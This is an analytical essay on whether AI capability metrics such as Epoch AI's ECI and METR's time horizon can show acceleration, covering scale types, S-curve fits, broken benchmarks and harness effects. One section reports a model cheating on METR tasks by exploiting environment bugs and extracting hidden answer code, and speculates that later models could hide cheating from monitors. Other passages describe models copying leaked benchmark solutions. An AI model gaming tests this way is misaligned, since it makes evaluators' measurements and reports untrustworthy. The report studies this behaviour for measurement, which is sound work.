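METR's own measurements give a similar result. The time horizon rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to at least 16 hours for the latest model, which is about 2.2 doublings in seven or eight months. METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so GPT-5's corrected horizon could be as low as 171 minutes, which would make the increase about 2.5 doublings. The implied doubling time is about three to four months, or shorter if the latest model's horizon is well above 16 hours.

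This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The rule for converting ECI points comes from models that METR tested, so it partly builds METR's trend into the ECI estimate. GPT-5's horizon is also very uncertain. The top of METR's 95% interval was eight hours, only one doubling short of 16 hours. The readings fit a doubling time of about four months, but two models are too few to establish it.

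Starting from an older measurement would make progress look faster. GPT-5's first published horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, on METR's original suite. Starting there would add about two-thirds of a doubling only because the tasks had changed. The problem is worse for the 80% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded 25 minutes for GPT-5 on the original suite, and Naam gives four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That looks like 3.3 doublings in less than eight months, but some of the increase comes from the new suite and from METR's correction to its curves.

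Converting the two percentage scores into rates of general progress requires knowing how steeply scores on each test rise with ability. On ARC-AGI-2, the increase from 9.9% to 84.6% multiplies the odds of success by about 50. If the test had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, the ECI equation would convert this into a gain of almost 19 points in six months, compared with the index's usual rise of about seven. ARC-AGI-2 may have a much steeper slope, or models may have improved unusually quickly on this kind of puzzle. Deep Think also uses extra computation on each attempt, which may account for part of the gain.

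Results from a single developer can suggest yet another speed. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, although he attributes much of the company's public acceleration to catching up with its competitors. The ECI's record-setting scores show no comparable change over the year. Anthropic may have sped up while the best models overall did not, or its internal tests may have favoured the abilities it was improving most.

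## Whether the shape of a trend line carries meaning

The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024, while METR's time horizon has risen exponentially. The two charts mostly describe the same models, and one measure converts roughly into the other. Under the conversion that Ho and colleagues found, the leading models' steady yearly gain in capability multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, which means it doubles about every four months. The same progress can therefore look steady on the first chart and accelerating on the second. To tell whether AI is speeding up, we need to know whether either vertical axis measures ability in equal units.

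### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race show who beat whom, but not by how much. On an interval scale, one unit means the same amount everywhere. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as that from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one value can be twice another, as with lengths and times.

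Progress is accelerating if a recent gain is larger than an earlier gain over an equal period. Comparing the sizes of gains requires at least an interval scale. Saying that AI is twice as capable as before requires a ratio scale.

Three OpenAI models show how much the choice of scale matters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5 ECI scores of 125.8, 142.3 and 150. Their horizons on METR's original suite are 5.4, 39 and 137 minutes. The table converts the gains into yearly rates.

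| Measure | GPT-4 to o1 | o1 to GPT-5 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points a year | 9.3 | 12.1 | 1.3 times |
| Doublings of the horizon a year | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 times |
| Minutes of horizon a year | 19 | 154 | 8 times |

All three measures rank the models in the same order, but the speed-up could be 30%, 70% or eightfold, depending on the measure. A scale that compressed the top of the ECI a little more would show a slowdown.

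### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

On some BIG-bench tasks, small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. Many people took these jumps as a sign that abilities can appear without warning, but *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of them to the way researchers scored the answers.

Suppose the correct answer is five tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the model passes with probability p⁵. As p rises in equal steps from 50% to 90%, the pass rate goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. The score rises slowly at first and then quickly, even though per-token accuracy improves steadily.

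Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by counting the wrong tokens, and the jumps in performance became gradual improvements. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-bench occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. By choosing such rules, they produced jumps in image-recognition models that had shown none.

Someone who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from four correct digits out of five, so for that person a jump in fully correct answers is a real jump in usefulness. Accuracy per token is therefore not necessarily the true measure of ability. The dispute did show, however, that a sudden change in a score is not enough to establish a sudden change in the model.

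### How the ECI's formula sets the size of its units

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argued that neither the ECI nor the time horizon is an interval scale of AI capability, so neither can show whether progress is accelerating.

His argument about the ECI starts with the S-shaped logistic curve that Epoch AI uses to relate capability to test scores. Epoch AI can choose any zero and unit for the capability scale because changing them, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't affect how gaps in capability compare. The shape of the curve matters more, because it determines how many units of capability separate two scores.

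Suppose the best score on a single benchmark is 50% in the first year, then 73%, 88% and 95%. The table shows the capability gains implied by these scores under three different S-shaped curves. The units differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Assumed curve | First gain | Second gain | Third gain | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Steady |
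| Normal | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.49 | Slowing |
| Cauchy | 0.89 | 1.66 | 4.12 | Accelerating |

The Cauchy curve approaches 100% much more slowly than the others, so the last few percentage points count as a large achievement when it is used. The scores alone do not determine which curve is right.

Using many benchmarks helps measure the distances between models, because a model near the top of one test may be in the middle of another. But this works only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. Ho and colleagues chose an S-shape because they expected scores to rise roughly in line with capability except near the top and bottom of a test, and they point out that scores tend to follow such a curve over time and as training compute grows. Lewis doubts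 that all benchmarks share exactly one shape.

He doesn't think a different curve would change the broad picture much. Replacing each model's ECI score with its rank produces a similar chart, and the two correlate at about 0.97. He is more concerned about how models and tests get into the index.

### When tests change along with the models

A chart of ranks would be a poor measure of speed because developers control when they release models. If a company divides one large improvement into 100 small releases, the top rank rises by 100 places instead of one, even though the final model is identical.

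The ECI is less crude than this, but Lewis argues that it similarly depends on benchmark makers, who design tests to separate the models available at the time. If AI progress slowed while new tests became sensitive to smaller and smaller differences, scores on the newest tests could still rise as fast as ever. The ECI's slope term is meant to correct for this by estimating each test's sensitivity, but that correction also relies on all tests sharing one curve.

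A trend line can also change slope because the mix of tests changes. If models improve by 10 points a year in coding and by 4 in everything else, an index that weights the two equally rises by 7 points a year. If new benchmarks increase the weight of coding to three-quarters, the index rises by 8.5 points a year, which is 21% faster, even though models are improving at the same rate as before in both areas.

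Lewis sees signs of such a change in the ECI's data. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or twice as steep if the fit omits a penalty that pulls slopes towards zero. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. We would expect steeper slopes if the tests had moved towards the new models' strengths, but the slopes could also be steeper because benchmark makers now write tasks of more uniform difficulty, so this evidence is only suggestive.

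### Why the time horizon grows exponentially

Minutes are a ratio scale, so a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon. Lewis objects that minutes of human work are not units of AI ability.

He first shows that the horizon closely follows a simpler number, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of about six percentage points in that share. In Epoch AI's figures for the original suite, for example, o3 has an average score of 65% and a horizon of 91 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5 has 75% and 289 minutes, a difference of ten points and 1.7 doublings.

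METR's method makes a close match likely. Every model attempts the same tasks, so the number it passes almost determines the ability value in METR's formula, and that value is the logarithm of the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* similarly argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the exponential trend.

Lewis accepts that the exponential trend is still an empirical finding, because METR timed people separately from the models and longer tasks might have turned out to be no harder for AI. But he thinks the trend may be exponential because of how people work. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Someone with little training might need weeks of study to solve a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics solves quickly, yet few people would call the student hundreds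 of times better at mathematics. Research on test-taking also finds that completion times spread out on a logarithmic scale and that ability acts as a multiplier. If human time does grow exponentially with difficulty, steady gains in an AI model's ability would produce exponential growth in its horizon.

### One model update against all earlier progress

Lewis tests the opposite view, that a minute of horizon is a unit of ability, by applying it to two Anthropic models. METR's January table listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and METR later put Claude Opus 4.6 at 719. On this view, the 399-minute increase would mean that a single update, about three months after the previous model, added more ability than all earlier work on AI, from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

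These two figures come from slightly different calculations, because METR published the first before its March 2026 correction. Lewis uses 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, which makes the step larger, at 426 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is about 1.3 doublings, a tenth of the roughly 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.6 is a somewhat extreme example, because its horizon was much shorter when METR's public tasks were excluded, and the step would then probably be smaller than all earlier progress combined. But any quantity that keeps doubling gains as much in its latest doubling as it had gained before, so the same problem would soon arise with a later model.

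Someone could accept the strange conclusion by defining ability as the amount of paid labour a model can replace. Employers often pay by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. Lewis finds this more plausible than treating minutes as units of intelligence, but he doubts that economic value follows the horizon so closely. While horizons grew about fivefold, METR's estimates of how fast programmers work with AI rose far less.

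### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The best-known claim of this kind is Epoch AI's finding that progress accelerated by about 90% in April 2024. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a break to the scores of the 17 models that set an ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year afterwards, a ratio of 1.85.

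Two lines can always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Two lines scored better than one on both, although the advantage on BIC was modest, equivalent to odds of about 6 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines beat one on BIC in about 80% of cases. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size of the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. If the ECI is an interval scale, these results support a speed-up but leave its size and date uncertain.

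The change may also have been gradual, as Ho and colleagues point out about accelerations in general. Epoch AI's first analysis did not compare the break with a smooth curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted results over the following six months. For the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a mathematics index, the best description was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

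The timing of the break does not perfectly match the arrival of reasoning models. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* looked for a break in METR's horizons and repeated the search thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. Half of the estimated dates fell between February and early May 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Epoch AI's analysis of METR's data put the break in October. Fitting one line before a date and another after it may be a poor way to describe a period when both reasoning and non-reasoning models were on sale.

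Lewis objects that the ECI and METR's horizon may share a distortion, in which case their agreement would not confirm that AI progress sped up. METR's original suite combines very short tasks with the longer HCAST tasks, and the trend steepens at about the point where models move from the first set to the second. An HCAST task resembles a chain of small steps that must all succeed. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a chain of 20 steps rises from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement would therefore look faster on HCAST, much as all-or-nothing scoring produced the jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues studied. Lewis thinks the newer reasoning benchmarks had a similar effect on the ECI.

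WeirdML fits this account because it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so its trend line does not join results from easy and sensitive tests. Epoch AI has another explanation, which is that WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real break in the trend. Lewis calls his own evidence far from conclusive. A better test would run models from before and after 2024 on one unchanged set of tasks, all about equally sensitive and with room for improvement at both ends.

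The same objection applies to METR's estimate, reported by Globaia, that progress at Anthropic has about doubled, because the estimate is based on a benchmark trend that uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

### An S-shaped curve for the same horizons

Researchers also disagree about whether METR's horizons are growing exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and found that growth on the curve slows after 6 June 2025. They offered the curve as a plausible alternative and accepted that exponential growth might continue.

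Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes against METR's horizons, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Recent models have the longest horizons, so they dominate the error when it is measured in minutes. Predicting 10 minutes for a model with a horizon of 5 adds 25 to the sum of squares, while missing a horizon of 162 minutes by just 10% adds about 260. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they checked the curve only against the data they had fitted it to.

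Later models provide a more direct test of the curve. An S-curve of this kind never exceeds twice its height at the turning point. Leading models had horizons of about 90 to 110 minutes at the turning point, around June 2025, so the ceiling should be near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which the sample left out, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite, though its margin of error included 200. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of seven to 12 hours, depending on which tasks METR counts, and Claude Mythos Preview has one of 16 hours or more. Both are too far above the ceiling for changes in the suite to explain, so the simple S-curve has failed as a forecast.

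Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to reject. It multiplies an S-curve for basic language ability by a term containing a second S-curve for reasoning. They estimated that the language curve passed its turning point in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would pass its own in June 2026. They proved that a product of S-curves with staggered turning points can keep growing by large factors until the last turning point, and then levels off. A series of separate advances could therefore look like one exponential trend, but the growth would end unless researchers found another advance as large as reasoning.

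The two-part model gives nearly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until July 2026, so earlier data cannot show which is right. Extending METR's original doubling time of 207 days from GPT-5 gives a horizon of five to eight hours in March 2026, depending on the suite. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was higher, at least 16 hours, which is evidence against an early plateau but does not rule out a later one. METR's November update, which used estimated task lengths, also found no obvious slowdown.

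An S-curve is hard to detect in advance because, well before its turning point, it almost coincides with an exponential. The table shows how far the curve has fallen below that exponential if the horizon doubles every four months.

| Time before the turning point | Shortfall of the S-curve |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 11% |
| 8 months | 20% |
| 4 months | 33% |
| At the turning point | 50% |

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) describes the usual error bars as a factor of about two in each direction. A single horizon at half the expected value would therefore be barely distinguishable from noise, even at the turning point. Several horizons together are more informative. METR can also compare models with each other somewhat more precisely, because the models tend to pass and fail the same tasks.

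The newest models' time horizons most affect the trend's apparent shape and are the least certain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the mistake METR corrected in March had shortened weak models' horizons and lengthened strong models', which made the trend too steep. METR's rough correction for errors in task lengths made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. An adjustment that affects only the end of a line can make a steepening trend straight.

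*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reached a similar conclusion by fitting four shapes to results up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. One was METR's exponential, two allowed growth to become faster than exponential, and one levelled off. All four predicted the results almost equally well. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the alternatives would probably fit worse if the data went back to GPT-2. The analyst added the older models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

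The curves give widely different forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates when the time horizon will reach 125 years of human work, a level used in some forecasts of fully automated programming. The 95% interval is June 2031 to October 2033 for the exponential and July 2028 to March 2032 for one of the faster curves. The curve that levels off almost never reaches 125 years. These intervals leave out uncertainty about which shape is right, so a forecast based on one curve is less certain than its published range suggests.

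### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some claims hold on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. GPT-5 ranks above o1, and o1 above GPT-4, whether we use ECI points, minutes or logarithms. The date on which a model first completed a particular task and the order in which tasks were first completed also don't depend on the scale.

A few comparisons between gaps also hold whichever scale is used. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 must be larger than the gain from o1 to GPT-5, because the first includes the second. But the gains from GPT-4 to o1 and from o1 to GPT-5 don't overlap, so which is larger can depend on the scale. The gain from GPT-4 to o1 was about twice as large as the other in ECI points, but only about a third as large in minutes.

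Claims that progress was steady, sped up by 90% or is levelling off may be true of ECI points or of minutes on METR's time horizon. Applying them to ability requires a further argument that equal steps on these scales are equal steps in ability. Similarly, a doubling of METR's horizon is a doubling in hours of human work on METR's kind of task, and should not be read as a doubling of intelligence.

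A scale can still be useful for forecasting even if its units aren't meaningful. On METR's original suite, the horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 to 137 minutes for GPT-5. A straight line through those two points reaches 16 hours in late 2030 if the horizon is plotted in minutes, but in August 2026 if it is plotted on a logarithmic scale. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview passed 16 hours in the spring of 2026, though the change of suite raised it a little. The logarithmic forecast was much more accurate, which is a good reason to plot horizons that way, even if nobody can show that equal distances on the chart are equal gains in ability.

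## Keeping scores comparable when tests are replaced or revised

A trend line shows progress only if its first and last scores come from the same kind of measurement, but few batteries stay the same for even a year. Costa treats a score as the result of the model's ability, the test version, the prompts and tools, the computing budget, the judge who marks the answers, and noise. A change in any of these except ability can change the trend line even if the models stay the same.

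### Saturated, leaked and faulty tasks

When scores on a benchmark stop rising, it can be hard to tell whether the models or the test has reached a limit. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

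OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that requires details missing from the problem description. One test requires a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for extra features. In one case, the tests cover three bugs in a mathematics library, but the description covers only one.

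Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no ordinary solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result. The slowdown was therefore poor evidence that coding ability was levelling off.

Some models passed faulty problems anyway, apparently because they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the whole six-month gain. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about what they remembered. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, and Google's model needed only a problem's identification code. This is strong evidence of contamination, but it does not show how many points each model gained from it.

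OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249.

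Faulty tests can raise scores as well as lower them. Some tests in SWE-bench Pro reject good fixes, but others check so little that incomplete fixes pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Even so, the faults cannot explain the whole rise. If the earliest model failed all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken, and the latest model passed all of them, those tasks would account for 34 of the 57 points. The other 23 points would equal a rise of about 35 percentage points on the remaining 482 tasks.

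Epoch AI found even more errors in FrontierMath. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it released a corrected edition, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

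backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays Epoch AI's finding that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Comparisons between models on the old edition were therefore mostly sound. A line that joined the two editions would be misleading, because it would show a jump in June 2026 that no new model had caused.

### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation to a summary. The table gives some results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on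 ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness, and the run was slightly cheaper.

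Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. With both models in the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points instead of 92, and the other 37 points come from the change of harness.

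Sol's own scores also depend heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public puzzles in the official harness, and 38.3% once OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol repeatedly had to work out the game again.

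OpenAI thinks evaluators should use the settings customers get in its products. ARC Prize replies that a shared interface allows a direct comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the puzzles under those conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both results, labeling those from the shared interface "Standard" and those from a company's own harness "Provider Adapter". The Standard results are better for tracking progress over time, because a company can improve its harness at any time, and gains in the Provider Adapter results could then come partly from better software rather than better models.

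Changing the harness sometimes matters less. In January 2026 METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI developed, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, both well within the margins of error. METR attributes most of the difference between its old and new horizons to the tasks and to chance.

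### Whether cheating counts as success

Some models pass tasks by breaking the rules, and evaluators must decide how to score those passes. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested in its usual harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

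If METR counts these attempts as failures, which is its normal rule, Sol's 50% time horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, changing the scoring rule alone shifts the result by about a year and a half of progress.

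The normal rule treats Sol like earlier models, but it may underestimate Sol, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model.

The figures of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on how much cheating METR catches, because undetected cheating counts as success. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. If later models hide their cheating better, more of it will count as success and their horizons will grow. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a new harness could change the cheating rate.

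METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This may be a sensible way to judge one model's risks, but if METR needs the trend to interpret Sol's result, it cannot also use that result to test the trend.

### Corrected statistics

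METR's March 2026 correction changed its trend line without any new test runs. METR fits each model's curve by choosing the horizon and slope that make the model's results most probable. Until 3 March, METR also subtracted the square of the slope as a penalty. Statisticians often use such penalties to keep a fit from following noise, but this one made the curves too shallow.

A shallower curve exaggerates progress because it lengthens strong models' 50% horizons and shortens weak models'. In an invented example, a strong model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and a weak model on 20%. If both curves have a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the strong model's 50% horizon is 5.0 hours and the weak model's is 12 minutes. If the slope is 0.5, the horizons are 6.8 hours and 9 minutes. The penalty made the curves shallower and so exaggerated progress, and removing it cut recent models'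 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Statistical mistakes are easier to correct for than changes of task. METR could recalculate every horizon from the results of past attempts, whereas new tasks require new runs. Further revisions may follow. METR compared several kinds of curve by fitting each to all but one family of tasks and predicting the results on the family left out. The predictions were best when all models shared a single slope, but METR does not use a shared slope to calculate its published horizons.

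### An index that changes version

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index, and often updates the mix. Version 4.1.1, released in August 2026, used new AI models to grade answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Scores rose slightly, and Claude Opus 5 led with 63. Version 4.2, announced on 4 September, removed GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, added harder office and document tasks, and gave more weight to private test sets (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

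Version 4.3 then adopted a new edition of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench and replaced a test of banking support. On this version, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 53. TNW reported that before version 4.2, GPT-6 Astra had scored 61, five points behind Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1 had scored 66. A plot of the published figures would show the best score rising from 63 to 66 and then falling to 53, although no model had become worse.

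According to Artificial Analysis, the index has since reached version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language models, records the date each time he retrieves data and checks the index version before updating scores, because score differences between versions may come from changes in the tests as well as the models.

### Converting old scores to new ones

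The simplest way to link an old test to a new one is to fit a straight line to the scores of models that have taken both:

g(new) = a + b·g(old)

Here g is the scale on which the researchers express the scores, such as percentages or logarithms. a shifts every score by the same amount, and b stretches or shrinks the gaps between models. If b is 1, the new test may be harder or easier than the old one, but the gaps between models stay the same on that scale.

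If time horizons are expressed on a base-2 logarithmic scale and a and b are both 1, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. If b were 1.2, five doublings on the old suite would become six on the new one, so progress would look 20% faster even though the models were identical.

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 when it moved from Time Horizon 1 to Time Horizon 1.1. In an August 2026 preprint, Costa estimated b for the two suites from seven models with horizons on both. The estimate was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so the new suite widened the differences between models.

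This stretch could explain most of the faster growth that METR reported after the change. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite. Dividing that by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR measured on the new one. METR also thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new suite may still be better overall, as METR believes, but the drop from 165 to 131 days is not evidence that AI progress sped up.

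The value of b is uncertain. When Costa left out one model at a time, it ranged from 1.126 to 1.275. A fit to the seven pairs of horizons that METR published in January gives about 1.26. Costa used METR's data from August, after the March correction, which may explain the difference. His method also treats the old horizons as exact. Random errors in them would normally make b too small, so the true value could be larger.

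### How the scale changes the conversion

With percentage scores, the choice of g can determine whether a new test appears to spread scores further apart than the old one. Suppose two models score 70% and 90% on an old test, and 45% and 75% on its replacement. The gap has grown from 20 to 30 percentage points, so b is 1.5. But the better model's odds of success are about four times the other's on both tests, so on a log-odds scale b is close to 1.

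The table compares this invented case with what Costa found for six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

| Scale | b in the invented example | b from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds (logit) | 0.96 | 0.976 |
| Normal curve (probit) | 1.06 | 1.043 |
| Percentages | 1.50 | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 2.03 | 1.984 |

MMLU-Pro leaves the gaps between models almost unchanged on the first two scales but doubles them on the last. Log odds suit scores limited to between 0% and 100%, and the ECI's equation also uses them, but this does not prove that they are the right scale. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, more answer options and a greater emphasis on reasoning. Costa therefore uses the comparison to test the assumptions behind linking, not as a conversion table.

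### How many shared models a link needs

Six or seven shared models can reveal only large distortions. Costa calculated that these two links had about an 80% chance of detecting a stretch or shrinkage of 25%. The MMLU link would need 23 models, and the METR link 31, to detect a 10% change as reliably. METR had horizons for 33 models on its original suite and re-estimated only 14 on the next, so it would have had to rerun almost all 33. These numbers assume that the noise and the spread of scores stay the same. Choosing models that cover the whole range could reduce the number needed.

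A 10% distortion matters for long forecasts. A horizon that doubles every four months doubles nine times in three years. If progress looks 10% faster, the forecast has 9.9 doublings, which makes the projected horizon almost twice as long. METR's November 2026 suite, TH2, gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, compared with about four months on the recent part of the original chart. Progress therefore looks 11% faster on TH2, and METR would need a much larger link than the ones Costa studied to tell whether the difference came from the models or the tasks.

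A second group measuring the same models with different tasks could help expose such distortions. But METR supplied 73% of the quantitative results in Costa's record. By a standard measure of concentration, the record is as varied as one with 1.85 equally large sources. A stretch in METR's scale would therefore affect most of the quantitative evidence, with few independent results to reveal it.

### What each remedy costs

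Keeping tasks secret makes contamination less likely, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. FrontierMath's problems are mostly unpublished, and Epoch AI announced widespread errors almost a year after the hardest tier was completed in June 2025. SWE-bench Verified is public, so its solutions leaked into training data, but anyone can inspect the faulty tests. OpenAI recommends private tasks written by experts and graded by trained people, as in GDPval, but concedes that this takes a lot of resources.

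Test makers can also keep some old tasks in the new suite as anchors. METR kept 155 of its 170 original tasks, 102 of them unchanged. Anchors are useful only if they cover a wide range of difficulty, because a task that every recent model passes does not show how those models differ. Anchors also take time and money that could go to new tasks.

The most direct way to keep scores comparable is to rerun old models on the new tasks while those models are still available. METR could not rerun some models because their developers had withdrawn them, and others, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the harness. It tested o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks shortly before those models became unavailable. Each evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks and involves about 1,000 runs.

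Costa suggests repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Testing could then continue even if a developer withdrew a model, but the panel would need to include strong models to be useful at the top of the scale. METR has measured several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, yet Costa's record has no METR horizon for any of its 35 open-weight systems.

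Evaluators can fix the budget by giving every model the same tools and the same amount of computation, but this may underestimate models that make good use of more resources. Testing each model at several budgets avoids this but costs much more. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses, at a total listed cost of about $358,500 for the 12 runs.

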